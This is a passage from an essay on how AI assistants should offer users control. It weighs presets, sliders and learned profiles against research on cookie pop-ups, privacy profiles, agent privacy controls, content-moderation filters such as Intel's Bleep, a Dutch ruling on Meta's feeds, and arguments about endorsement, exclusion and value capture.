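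Yet only 17 of the 1,280 answers across both experiments (1.3%) used the lists to accept a specific selection of purposes or companies. The lists must therefore have worked mainly by changing how people answered the general question. Seeing the companies may have alarmed people, especially since some had plainly gibberish names. The lists also gave people another way to refuse, because every box started unticked and they could submit the page as it was. A detailed list can thus inform people even when few of them use it to make detailed choices. Similarly, a page showing exactly what a preset changes might help someone choose between two presets, even if she never adjusted anything on it.

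What people saw first mattered more than how many choices they had. When Nouwens and colleagues moved the "reject all" button off the first page, acceptance rose by 22 to 23 points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93% of cases. They were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so the general public might explore even less. But each participant answered 32 pop-ups, and someone who chooses a setting once may take more care.

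Real websites make detailed refusal even harder. Nouwens and colleagues used software to examine the pop-ups on 680 popular British sites. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56% had already ticked some optional boxes. Sites that listed the companies involved named a median of 315, and the descriptions on a typical site would take about half an hour to read. The researchers also cite an experiment in which ticking the options in advance raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. A long list of choices does little to protect users if the company setting the defaults benefits from one of the answers.

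### The control paradox

More control can also make people less careful. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2010) reports three online surveys that varied how much control students had over the publication of their personal information, but not how much they had over who would then see or use it. Students with more control over publication were more willing to disclose sensitive information, even though the risk from other people was no smaller.

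According to a summary by Carnegie Mellon University (2012), where the researchers worked, people with more privacy controls shared more sensitive information with larger and possibly riskier audiences. Acquisti said that people who felt more in control "took more privacy risks more often". In the published version, Brandimarte and colleagues argue that technology meant to protect people can leave them more exposed if they become willing enough to disclose information.

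What people disclose is therefore a poor guide to what they want. People often say that they care about privacy and then give their data away. In *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, Cofone (2026) uses an online field experiment to argue that this apparent inconsistency comes from uncertainty about the risks. If so, a company can't assume that a user who shares her data is happy for it to build a profile of her.

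With an assistant, the control paradox could take two forms. In the first, which is close to what Brandimarte and colleagues studied, a page where the woman can read and delete memories might make her comfortable describing her quarrels with her manager in detail, although deleting an entry later would not undo the advice it had already shaped. The second involves value settings. Because she set her own risk level to 7, she might treat advice to resign as her own judgement and check it less carefully, although the company decided what 7 means. This second form is a guess, because the surveys were about disclosing data, not relying on advice.

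Presets could have the same effect. The surveys varied control over publication, not the number of settings, and a person can feel very much in control after pressing one clearly labelled button.

### Privacy profiles, the closest equivalent of presets

Some researchers have tried to replace long lists of privacy settings with a few profiles that people can choose from. In *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application*, Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues describe earlier studies that built such profiles from the preferences of 27 people, who had carried location trackers for three weeks and said who should have been able to see where they were at different times. The researchers grouped the participants with k-means clustering, the procedure described earlier for improving a menu. For sharing location with advertisers or people at the same university, three profiles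 matched the preferences much better than two, and a fourth improved the match very little.

The theory of small menus predicts this result when people differ in only a few independent ways. But 27 people is a very small sample. The studies also measured only how well profiles fitted preferences that people had already expressed, so they could not show what would happen when people used the profiles.

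Wilson and colleagues tested this with a working phone app. Of the 33 people who completed the study, about half began with a profile-based setup that asked two questions: which friends could always see the participant's location, and which could see it only when the participant was at work. The others wrote their own rules, which could depend on the friend, the time and the place. Both groups could then edit their rules. Each evening for three weeks, participants reviewed about 20 imaginary requests in which real friends asked for their location at places they had been that day, and said whether they were satisfied with how their settings would have responded.

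Over the three weeks, the profile group was satisfied with 81% of the outcomes, and the group with its own rules was satisfied with 82%. The profile group's satisfaction rose from 70% in the first week to 86% in the third. Most people in both groups changed their rules, but the median number of changes was only one. For these users, a rough starting point and a small correction worked about as well as detailed rules, though there were too few people to rule out a modest difference.

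However, the profile group shared much more, with settings that granted 51% of requests, compared with 36% for the people who wrote their own rules. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which is more lenient. If the difference is real, two ways of setting up the same app led people to share quite different amounts but left them equally satisfied. Wilson and colleagues say that other profiles could probably be designed to make people share less.

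Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a preset suits someone. People may adjust their standards to the settings they start with, and a preset that made an assistant's advice bolder could leave users just as content as one that made it more cautious. The result also seems to conflict with the control paradox, because people with simpler controls shared more. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the profiles were easier to understand, which may have made people more comfortable with them.

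A system could also ask people a few questions and recommend a profile, so that they didn't have to compare the profiles themselves. Knijnenburg found that recommendations for location sharing could balance ease of use with control, but could also influence what people chose. A high acceptance rate would therefore not prove that the recommendations were right, and the same applies to an assistant that recommends presets.

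### Privacy controls in AI agents

AI assistants now have many privacy settings of their own. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) audited the documentation of 30 assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies in October 2026. Agents are AI systems that act for a user, for example by booking a flight. The researchers counted 788 settings and actions, about 26 per product, that let users limit how a product behaves or uses their data.

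Many users would still struggle to find out what happens to their data. The documentation stated the default for only 40% of these controls, and for just 19% of the opt-outs that people have to request from the company. This is a serious omission because many people never change a default. Some useful controls were also rare. Only 7 of 29 products let users opt out of data use for analytics or product improvement, and only 6 of 30 let them opt out of review by human staff.

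Even a control with a clear name can mislead. Several products offer temporary or incognito chats, whose names suggest that they disappear when closed. Kochar and colleagues found that Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Companies can have good reasons to keep this data, such as detecting abuse. But someone who discussed her resignation in an incognito chat with Claude could not tell from the name that the company would still have it three weeks later. A label such as "Deleted after 30 days" would be clearer.

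One action can also partly undo another. If a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves her activity and then sends Google feedback, the feedback includes the last 24 hours of her chats, which Google may use to improve Gemini. The Facebook studies found errors even when people dealt with one kind of setting at a time, and interactions like the one in Gemini make it even harder for a user to know what she has agreed to.

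Kochar and colleagues propose sorting privacy controls into five groups: whether an agent may be present, what it may collect, what the company may do with the data, whether the agent stays after finishing a task, and which decisions it may make on its own. They built eight prototypes to show that such controls are feasible. In one, a user tells an assistant that she is vegetarian and on a tight budget, and later asks about restaurants. She can have each conversation discarded when it ends, keep an archive that she can read but the assistant won't use later, or keep the transcripts but stop the assistant from using them to build a model of her.

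These three choices are effectively presets for a learned profile, and a user can understand them without reading hundreds of inferences about herself. In principle, then, a small menu can control a finely personalized system. Kochar and colleagues did not test the options with users, and they warn that too many such choices would repeat the problems of cookie pop-ups.

The audit covers what companies say their controls do, not whether the controls work. According to Kochar and colleagues, the same setting can be easy or impossible for a user to verify. She can inspect her own computer to confirm that an agent running only there has not kept her data, but if the agent runs on a company's servers, she has to trust the company.

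### Where the comparison with assistants breaks down

Many privacy settings have an effect that anyone can check. Madejski and colleagues used a test account to see whether a stranger could open a post, and the answer was either yes or no. A mismatch rate is much harder to calculate for an assistant's behaviour. To check whether an assistant is "more candid", for example, a researcher would have to compare its answers to many questions under different settings, and reasonable people could disagree about which answers were candid.

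Settings that limit what a system infers are also hard to check. In another of the prototypes by Kochar and colleagues, a user who opts out of inference gets the same search results as before, so she can't tell from them whether the setting is on. The software still infers sensitive facts from her searches but doesn't save them. Controls over a learned profile have the same weakness. Kochar and colleagues also note that a system can follow every privacy setting and still undermine a user's autonomy through leading answers.

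In other ways, an assistant's settings may be easier to manage than Facebook's. The people in the study by Liu and colleagues had uploaded an average of 363 photos and had to choose an audience for every album, whereas a ChatGPT user can pick one base style for all her chats. If she dislikes the assistant's jokes, she will also notice within a few messages, while a Facebook user rarely finds out that a stranger has looked at her photos. People would therefore probably end up with the wrong style setting less often than the high error rates on Facebook suggest.

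Evidence from privacy settings may not exaggerate the problem for value settings. The woman who asks whether to resign sees the advice for a risk setting of 7 but not the advice she would have got at 4, so she has little reason to suspect that the setting is wrong. Gemini lets users make this kind of comparison by repeating an answer without personalization, but only for one question at a time and only if they think to ask.

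## What content-moderation controls show about value-laden settings

Social networks also let people choose how much offensive, sexual or political material they see. These controls are value settings, because they change what a service recommends or withholds. No assistant described so far has a comparable setting for its advice, so moderation is the closest precedent for what might happen if one did. Here too, users rarely see what a stricter or looser filter would have shown them.

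### From three levels to half a million combinations

Instagram's Sensitive Content Control has three presets. Meta's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021) lists them as Allow, Limit and Limit Even More. Limit was the default, and people under 18 could not choose Allow. Instagram's *Updates to the Sensitive Content Control* uses the plainer names More, Standard and Less, which still don't explain what each level lets through. The control is also narrower than its name suggests, since it limits sensitive posts only from accounts the user doesn't follow, according to Instagram's help page.

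A separate setting covers politics. In the version Nerdschalk describes, the default excluded political posts by unfollowed accounts from people's recommendations, so Instagram had made a value judgement for anyone who never opened the menu.

Teenagers on Instagram have a stricter default, modelled on film ratings. Meta's *Instagram Expands Teen Accounts Inspired by 13+ Content Ratings* (2026) describes a "13+" setting that began in four countries in October 2025 and has since expanded internationally. The setting hides or stops recommending posts with strong language, marijuana paraphernalia and some risky stunts, and teenagers need a parent's permission to leave it. Parents can also choose a stricter preset, Limited Content. Meta already applies the 13+ standard to its AI assistant too, which should not give teenagers answers that would feel out of place in a film with that rating.

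A familiar label can make a preset easier to understand, but it can also mislead. Two weeks after Meta first said that the "PG-13" film rating guided its teen setting, the Motion Picture Association, the film industry's trade body, sent a cease-and-desist letter. Meta agreed in a settlement to use the term much less and to add a disclaimer, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA's Limits on "PG-13" References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). The objection was reasonable, because a board of parents watches every film in full before rating it and Instagram posts get no such review. An assistant preset called "financial adviser" could similarly lead users to trust it as they would a human adviser.

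Twitch, a live-streaming service, combines presets with trait settings. Its AutoMod tool filters chat at five levels, from 0 (no filtering) to 4. According to Alphr's *How To Blacklist and Ban Words in Twitch Chat*, choosing a level sets the filtering for each category of abuse, and the streamer can then adjust each category separately. The first version, launched in late 2016, relied on preset levels. Petrocelli (2017) reported a few months later that users wanted to fine-tune what it blocked, so Twitch added lists of what to block and permit. Some of the people who tried the chatbot personality sliders wanted a similar combination of presets and individual settings. On Twitch, however, the broadcaster chooses the settings for viewers.

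*Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Bluesky, a social network, lets people choose whether to hide a category of content, show it, or put a warning on it. The warning is easy to understand because in every category it means that the post is still there and the reader decides whether to open it. An assistant could similarly point out that its advice assumes the user can afford to lose half her savings, and offer to answer again without that assumption.

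Bleep, a tool Intel announced in 2021 to silence abuse in video game voice chat, had the most fine-grained controls. It offered a four-level slider for each of nine categories of abuse and an on/off switch for the N-word, which makes 4⁹ × 2 = 524,288 combinations.

### Why Bleep drew ridicule

The categories in Intel's Bleep included misogyny, white nationalism, and racism and xenophobia, and the levels were "none", "some", "most" and "all". Vice's *Intel's Dystopian Anti-Harassment AI Lets Users Opt In for 'Some' Racism* objected that Intel was treating racism like a game's sound or graphics settings. Intel compared the tool to a volume control. A writer in Shacknews' *Intel responds to criticism of Bleep* likened it to ordering a burrito.

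One problem was that the middle levels were ambiguous. When Vice asked how "some" white nationalism differed from none, Intel replied that the app was still a work in progress. "Some" could mean only the milder remarks or a share of all remarks, including the worst. Jhaver and colleagues built both kinds of slider for a simulated feed of 30 comments, 20 of them toxic to some degree. One slider removed the most toxic comments first, while the other removed five toxic comments at random with each step. Halfway along the second slider, a user could still see the worst comment in the feed. A risk setting of 7 out of 10 could likewise make all advice fairly bold, or make the assistant recommend the bold option in seven cases out of ten.

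Even the direction of Bleep's scale was unclear. Vice described the levels as how much abuse a user would hear, but *Haters Gonna Mute* described them as how much the software would filter out. A player who set racism to "all" would hear every racist remark under the first description and none under the second.

According to Jhaver and colleagues, much of the anger was about a scale that let users ask for the maximum amount of something hateful. They note that Twitch's similar sliders caused no comparable outcry, perhaps because a higher level on Twitch means more filtering. Yet level 0 on Twitch, like "all" on Bleep, lets everything through. Intel could therefore have avoided some of the ridicule by relabelling the sliders, without changing what the software did.

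But relabelling would not have explained "some racism". Many people object to racism on principle and don't have a preferred amount, so a scale suits it badly, whereas it works for swearing, which many people want less of without wanting none. An assistant with an honesty slider would have the same problem as the racism setting. At 7 out of 10, users could not know which answers to believe, and they might reasonably wonder why the company offered anything below 10.

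Some people thought Bleep would be useful despite the ridicule. One trans woman who plays games welcomed the chance to silence transphobia without muting people one at a time, and many of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed were especially keen on its separate categories.

### One toxicity threshold or one for each person

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley et al., 2021), which predates today's assistants, measured how much a personal setting could improve a filter. The researchers asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and at least some raters disagreed about 85% of the comments. They then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores from 0 to 1 how likely people are to find a comment toxic. A filter based on Perspective removes every comment that scores above a chosen threshold.

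With the best single threshold for everyone, the filter matched people's wishes 37% of the time. With a separate threshold for each person, it matched them 68% of the time on average, which Kumar and colleagues report as an 86% improvement. The personal threshold was more accurate for 71.5% of participants.

The 86% greatly overstates the benefit, because the single threshold was so poor. The researchers chose thresholds that maximized F1, which counts the unwanted comments a filter removes but not the other comments it correctly keeps. The single threshold with the highest F1 removed nearly everything. The published figures imply that people wanted to remove only about 35% of the comments, so a filter that removed nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal thresholds.

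The share of removed comments that people wanted removed rose from 35% to 60%, which is a better sign of progress. Even this probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers seem to have chosen and tested each person's threshold on the same few ratings. They also chose many of the comments because people were likely to disagree about them, so the gain could be smaller in an ordinary feed.

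A personal threshold also can't correct a filter that measures the wrong thing. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it harmless. Of the comments it most underrated, 39% were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Someone who wants to block such attacks but allow swearing can't do so at any threshold. For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which removes every comment.

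Sorting people by demographics helped little. When Kumar and colleagues set a threshold for each age group, accuracy rose by 20.6%. For the other traits they tried, such as religion, gender and politics, the change ranged from a small loss to a gain of about 11%. In later research on value profiles, Sorensen and colleagues had more success grouping people by their ratings. A short menu of filters could therefore work fairly well if its designers started from people's judgements instead of their demographics.

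One setting per person may still not be enough. *Take the Power Back* (2026) notes that some people may want to filter certain words from their news feed but not from their direct messages. It investigates which parts of Instagram need separate controls for activists targeted by hate speech.

### Toggles, sliders and the work of setting them

The simulated feed also had an on/off toggle for toxicity and a filter for words that users typed in. Jhaver and colleagues watched 24 people try all four controls and interviewed them for about 80 minutes each. They selected people who were likely to know or benefit from such tools, so the interviews are better evidence of what people liked and disliked than of how popular each design would be.

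Some participants found the toggle too crude and said it left only relentlessly positive comments. Most preferred the sliders but struggled to tell the levels apart. One suggested reducing the five levels to three because he saw so little difference between neighbouring ones. Others asked what "toxicity" meant, or what would happen to a comment that contained both name-calling, which they had allowed, and misogyny, which they had blocked.

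A setting can be easy to understand and still fail to do what its user wants. Word filters were the easiest control to understand, because anyone can predict what happens to a comment that contains a blocked word, but they worked badly. An Australian participant pointed out that a word most people find offensive is often friendly where he lives, and others worried about blocking members of minorities who had reclaimed a slur. People can also evade the filter by changing the spelling. To block a slur, the user first has to type it, which one participant found very uncomfortable.

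Example comments helped people understand the sliders, although one participant said the comments showed her what she was trying to avoid. Sample answers from an assistant would rarely have this drawback, so a company has less reason to leave them out.

Participants disagreed about how much effort the controls were worth. Some thought a platform's general rules would never suit their culture or tastes, so they were willing to spend time on the controls, but others were not. One, who used social media to relax at lunch, said of configuring filters that "this is supposed to be fun!" Another found that the more effort she put into her feed, the more irritated she became when unwanted posts still appeared. One participant proposed a single main slider with optional filters for particular topics, which is close to what Twitch offers.

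Many were reluctant to filter much. They feared missing something important or wanted to hear opinions they disliked. One woman who had received rape threats wanted to keep seeing threatening posts because they might warn her of danger offline.

### When people want one rule for everyone

Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. Between 66% and 73% wanted platforms to ban each kind, and between 70% and 73% wanted personal controls over it, so many people wanted both. When respondents had to choose one, 52.4% preferred personal control over hate speech, 52% over violent content and 55.3% over sexual content. With a sample this size, only the last figure is clearly a majority. Some people who wanted no moderation may also have chosen personal control,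 since they could have set it to filter nothing.

People who thought the content had more influence on others were less likely to choose personal control over common rules. For each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived influence, the odds of choosing personal control were about 26% lower for hate speech and 14% lower for sexual content. Strong supporters of free speech were more likely to choose personal control. These are correlations, so they don't show that worrying about others causes people to want common rules.

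People may also misjudge that influence. Participants rated the effect of hate speech on others at 5.3 out of 7 on average and its effect on themselves at 3.9. In a representative sample, the participants are also the "others" they are rating, so accurate ratings would produce about the same average for both. Jhaver and Zhang conclude that some of the support for moderation comes from overestimating the effect on others.

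The concern for others is still reasonable, because a personal filter protects only the person who uses it. If someone spreads a lie about a woman and she filters it out, her employer can still read it. Vice also feared that abusers would tell their targets to "just use Bleep", which would shift responsibility to the targets. Filters could also weaken protection for everyone else. Three people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed felt responsible for spotting and reporting abuse, but they can't report posts that their filters hide.

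For these reasons, Jhaver and colleagues argue that personal controls should supplement, not replace, a platform's own moderation. Their interviewees agreed that platforms should remove the worst material for everyone, and some pointed out that children and people with little technical skill may be unable to set up filters. Views outside the United States seem similar. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* describes a global survey in which most people wanted platforms to restrict threats and defamation. People agree less about who should take the lead. *People Are In Favor Of Social Media Moderation*, apparently reporting on the same survey, says that 35% would choose platforms, 31% individual users and 30% governments.

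An assistant's settings can affect other people more directly than a filter does. A filter hides what others have written, while an assistant writes new text and gives advice that its user may follow. If the woman with the business plan resigns because her assistant favours risk, her partner, who never chose a risk setting of 7, may have to cover the mortgage. If she asks for a message to her manager under a preset that puts winning arguments above keeping the peace, the manager has to deal with the result. ChatGPT's current base styles avoid part of this problem because they don't carry over into emails that users ask it to write. A value setting might carry over, since it could change the email's demands as well as its tone.

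Shared assistants also raise the question of who should choose the settings. On Twitch, the broadcaster sets the filter for the whole chat room, and viewers who dislike it can leave. Employees who share an assistant at work may not have that option.

People might therefore accept personal control over an assistant's jokes or reading suggestions, but want common rules for advice that puts others at risk. This is a guess based on the moderation survey, which did not cover assistants. Common rules would limit what presets, sliders and learned profiles could change.

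### A legal right to a choice that lasts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone wants to see. The law also requires platforms to give users control over recommendations and bans dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate people's choices. In effect, users can choose a feed with profiling or one without it. This choice is a value setting as well as a privacy setting because it changes which posts and opinions they see.

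Facebook and Instagram offered this choice but returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) also complained that Meta had hidden the non-profiled feed behind a logo, and that people who chose it lost direct access to their private messages. The group sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election.

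On 2 October the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that Meta had broken the law by failing to preserve users' choice of feed (Golunova, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, 2025). It ordered Meta to keep the setting when Dutch users changed sections or restarted the app, and to make the option easy to find. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court also rejected the idea that someone who moves to another part of the app is choosing to return to the profiled feed.

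Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months. It introduced them in about three, on 6 January 2026, although roughly 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) reported that Meta lost its appeal on 10 March. The appeal court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, according to Fabbri. Meta then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, where the case was still pending at the end of July. The Supreme Court will decide only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly, but its ruling could influence how other European countries interpret the same rules.

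Meta's design restored the default even for people who had rejected it. Assistants can have a milder version of this problem, as when a saved memory weakens a ChatGPT preset or an update overrides a chosen thinking time. The Dutch ruling covers only Meta's feeds, so it doesn't settle whether an assistant must preserve such choices. But its test is easy to apply to an assistant. A user picks a preset or turns off her profile, closes the app, and checks the next day whether her choice is still in force.

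It is not known how many people will use the lasting option. Fabbri raises the question but does not answer it, and in August 2025 the European Commission invited bids for research that would cover how often people switch to a feed without profiling.

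## Which approach better respects the user

The Dutch ruling rests on the idea that a company should respect a choice once a person has made it. A company can also respect someone by giving her what she wants, or by doing what she would approve of after thinking it over. People arguing about presets and personalization often switch between these ideas of respect without saying so.

### Three meanings of respect

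Suppose the woman who is thinking of resigning comes home after an argument with her manager and asks the assistant again whether to quit. She wants it to say yes. If respect means giving people what they want, the assistant should encourage her to quit.

A few months earlier, on a calmer day, she had decided not to leave until she had saved a year's expenses, and she has saved only eight months' worth. The assistant should remind her of that decision if respect means acting on what she would endorse on reflection. If respect means leaving her in charge of the choice, she should decide how much weight the assistant gives her savings, even if she decides badly.

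A user's control over an assistant is a matter of degree. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out that developers' system prompts take precedence over users' requests, and that style settings and preset personas mostly rank near the bottom of this hierarchy. The woman who picks "cautious" chooses a preset but not what it contains. In a survey of 109 people, Neumann and colleagues found overwhelming support for making system prompts visible. Respondents also wanted meaningful control over these prompts, but what counted as meaningful depended on the behaviour. For example, a person might be content with three options for tone but still want a say in how an assistant weighs her savings.

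### The endorsement argument for presets

One argument for presets appeals to what people would endorse on reflection:

1. Respecting a person means acting on what she would endorse on reflection.
2. Deliberately choosing a preset expresses that kind of endorsement.
3. A profile inferred from her behaviour may follow her impulses instead.
4. Presets therefore respect her more than an inferred profile does.

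Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give the best support for premise 3 in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would take them away.

In their model, a user looks at posts or videos one at a time. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulsive side and she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Otherwise her reflective side decides whether to leave. Each item is worth *v* to her reflective side until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, the expected length of her session is

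1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and the expected benefit to her reflective side is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

Let *W* be 1, *v* 1.5 and *q* 0.8. If the content has no impulsive pull, so that *p* is 0, she looks at five items on average and gains 2.5. If the platform raises *p* to about 0.71, she looks at 7.5 items and gains nothing. If it instead leaves *p* at 0 and makes the content interesting for longer, raising *q* to about 0.87, she also looks at 7.5 items but gains 3.75. A platform that measures only the length of her visits cannot tell the two changes apart, even if the people running it sincerely want to help her. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the content that keeps her longest leaves her with no benefit, and any further increase in *p* makes her quit.

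They don't conclude that behaviour is always misleading. A host can safely refill the salad bowl, and content that appeals to impulse can also be worth more to the reflective side. Their model is also about feeds, not advice. But if the woman chats longest on evenings after a quarrel, a system that learned from the length of her chats could easily treat her anger as a settled wish to leave.

But conversations contain more than impulses. She may also have told the assistant about her rule of saving a year's expenses. A profile that recorded this rule would be closer to her considered view than any preset. So whether premise 3 is true depends on what the profile is based on.

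In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested how well a system can infer values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people chatted for about a month with a chatbot whose instructions did not mention values. A language model then predicted each person's answers to the values questionnaire used by Poole and Jahanbakhsh. The predicted scores for the 19 values correlated moderately with people's own (about 0.58), and 64% were within one point on a six-point scale. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% thought the one based on their own answers represented them better, and 25% preferred the inferred one.

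One participant rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model inferred a 2. She thought the difference was fair because she cared about nature but did little for it, so the inferred score was closer to how she behaved. Her own answer was closer to what she endorsed, and it should count for more if reflective endorsement is what matters. But deliberate answers can also mislead. Another participant said that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves.

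A bigger problem for Premise 2 is that most people never choose a preset. Someone who keeps the default has not endorsed it, and someone who picks a preset by its name may not have endorsed what it does. The woman might choose "direct" because she dislikes padding, and get advice that also gives less weight to her savings. C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) compares adopting ready-made values to accepting a software licence, where the person consents but can only take or leave the whole package. The woman could also choose a preset on impulse, such as switching to "bold" on the night of the quarrel.

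The endorsement argument works for a person who understands what a preset does and chooses it in a calm moment. Even then, it supports deliberate choice rather than short menus. The system built by Poole and Jahanbakhsh adapts to each user in fine detail, but it learns from a questionnaire the user fills in, which measures values meant to be stable across situations. The endorsement argument is therefore no reason to prefer a preset to this system.

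### The exclusion argument for personalization

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on everyone's pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of the people who rate answers like them direct and 40% want careful caveats, the trained model will be direct, and the 40% will get answers that suit them poorly. Gârbacea's target is a single model for everyone, but the argument extends to short menus:

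1. People legitimately differ in what they want from an assistant, including in their values.
2. A short menu suits the most common outlooks.
3. People with rarer outlooks get a poor fit, often in several ways at once.
4. Giving them worse service because their outlook is rare, when a company could do better, shows them less respect than it shows other people.
5. Finer personalization therefore respects users more.

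A simple calculation illustrates premise 3. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on each of three independent features, such as directness, formality and detail. A default that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of people. The best three presets together fully suit 50%. Suiting everyone takes eight presets, and if the company adds them in order of popularity, the last people it reaches are the 6% who are in the minority on all three features.

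Premise 2 may even be too favourable to the default. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values expressed by leading models cluster near a socially approved extreme, not near the centre of the human population. Such a default could be a poor fit for many people with quite ordinary outlooks.

Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's theorem, a proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to how developers train models, but the broader point is that no way of pooling preferences is neutral between values. Menus aren't neutral either, because somebody has to decide which outlooks get a preset.

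Many of the paper's examples concern style, such as whether an explanation uses formal notation or everyday analogies. A poor fit is more serious when it involves values, because the advice itself can be wrong. Suppose the woman sends part of her salary to her parents every month out of duty. An assistant on the "cautious" preset might list the payments among the expenses she could cut to make her savings last longer. "Balanced" and "bold" might do the same, since the three presets differ only in how much risk they accept. Yet Gârbacea considers personalization clearly appropriate only for style, format and level of expertise, and wants safeguards such as transparency and user control for value-laden topics. Personalization is therefore easiest to justify in the areas where excluding users does the least harm.

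One objection to personalization is that most users already seem satisfied. Gârbacea replies that these users have never seen the personalized alternative. PRISM-X participants saw both, and on average they rated the individually trained model only slightly higher than the pooled one. But a small average gain could include large gains for a few people, who are the ones the exclusion argument is about.

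Defenders of presets can also reply that menus can grow, and that communities can write their own presets. An association of migrant families could publish one that treats support for parents as a fixed commitment. This would help the woman, but writing values as a group has a drawback that Nguyen calls value swamping. Nguyen describes joining colleagues across a university to defend the humanities. Nguyen wanted to push for creative hires, but the group settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color, because a changing set of representatives could track those targets over the years. A community's preset would similarly contain what its members could agree on and put into words, so it could again leave out members with unusual views. Nguyen suggests settling different values at different levels, much as a federal country leaves some laws to its states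 or towns.

Premise 5 also assumes that a finer system would recognize what is unusual about a person. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. It also scored values low when people hadn't mentioned them. One man rated the importance of his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had not come up. The study covered only 20 participants and one system, so it doesn't show that every learned profile has the same bias. But the woman may never mention her parents, because the payments are automatic and she has no questions about them. The system would then fall back on its usual assumptions, and her supposedly personalized answers would reflect a common outlook.

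A typed instruction such as "Treat the money I send my parents as fixed" would solve this problem. The exclusion argument is therefore a good reason to offer more than a short menu, but not to let the system infer the rest.

### The value-capture argument against presets

Nguyen describes a couple who went on a long European holiday with friends and skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. They probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but their fitness trackers gave them a clear score for steps and they had no such score for the other two. Nguyen calls this value capture, which happens when a person with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them and lets that version dominate her decisions in some part of life without adapting it.

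Applied to presets, the argument is:

1. A person's values are rich and still developing, and her life goes better if she adjusts them in the light of experience.
2. A value preset is a simplified set of values that a company wrote for millions of people, and she cannot adjust it.
3. If she lets the preset dominate her decisions, she stops adjusting her own values.
4. Presets therefore put her at risk of living by values that fit her badly, even if she chose them freely.

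Nguyen illustrates premise 1 with rock climbing. Trying to move up the standard difficulty scale made Nguyen miserable, but climbing became restorative when the aim was to find elegant climbs and move with control. Nobody else could easily have worked this out, because the evidence was how the climbing felt to Nguyen. Under this argument, people don't have to invent their own values and can take them from parents, friends or a religion, as long as they keep adapting them.

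Premise 3 is the weakest when applied to an assistant. Nguyen doesn't consider someone value-captured if she uses a simple rule as a stand-in for her fuller values and regularly checks whether it still serves them. If the woman picks "cautious" to balance her own optimism and drops it once the advice becomes timid, she remains in control. But capture could happen more gradually. She might still say that she values independence, her family and doing work she is proud of, but settle every decision by doing whatever the cautious assistant recommends. Value settings carry this risk, whereas a preset that only adds jokes hardly does.

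A preset is also less captivating than a fitness tracker because it doesn't give its user a score. According to Nguyen, metrics are attractive in large part because numbers are clear and easy to compare. A risk slider has more of this appeal than a preset. After setting it to 7, the woman might begin to think of herself as a 7 and ask whether a 7 would resign. Splitting a preset into numerical trait settings could therefore make value capture more likely.

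A learned profile avoids part of the problem. Nguyen complains that people subject to value capture get their values "off the rack", whereas a profile is fitted to the individual. But the system does the fitting, and it has only what the user has typed or shared. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues compared herself to the moon, of which people see only one side. A profile can't include the dread a user feels on a Sunday evening unless she mentions it.

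People can also come to accept a profile's description of them. The man who had rated national security 5 out of 6 agreed with the model's reason for scoring it lower, which was that he didn't really think about the subject. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent. In the second case, he was close to being captured by a value that the system had made specially for him.

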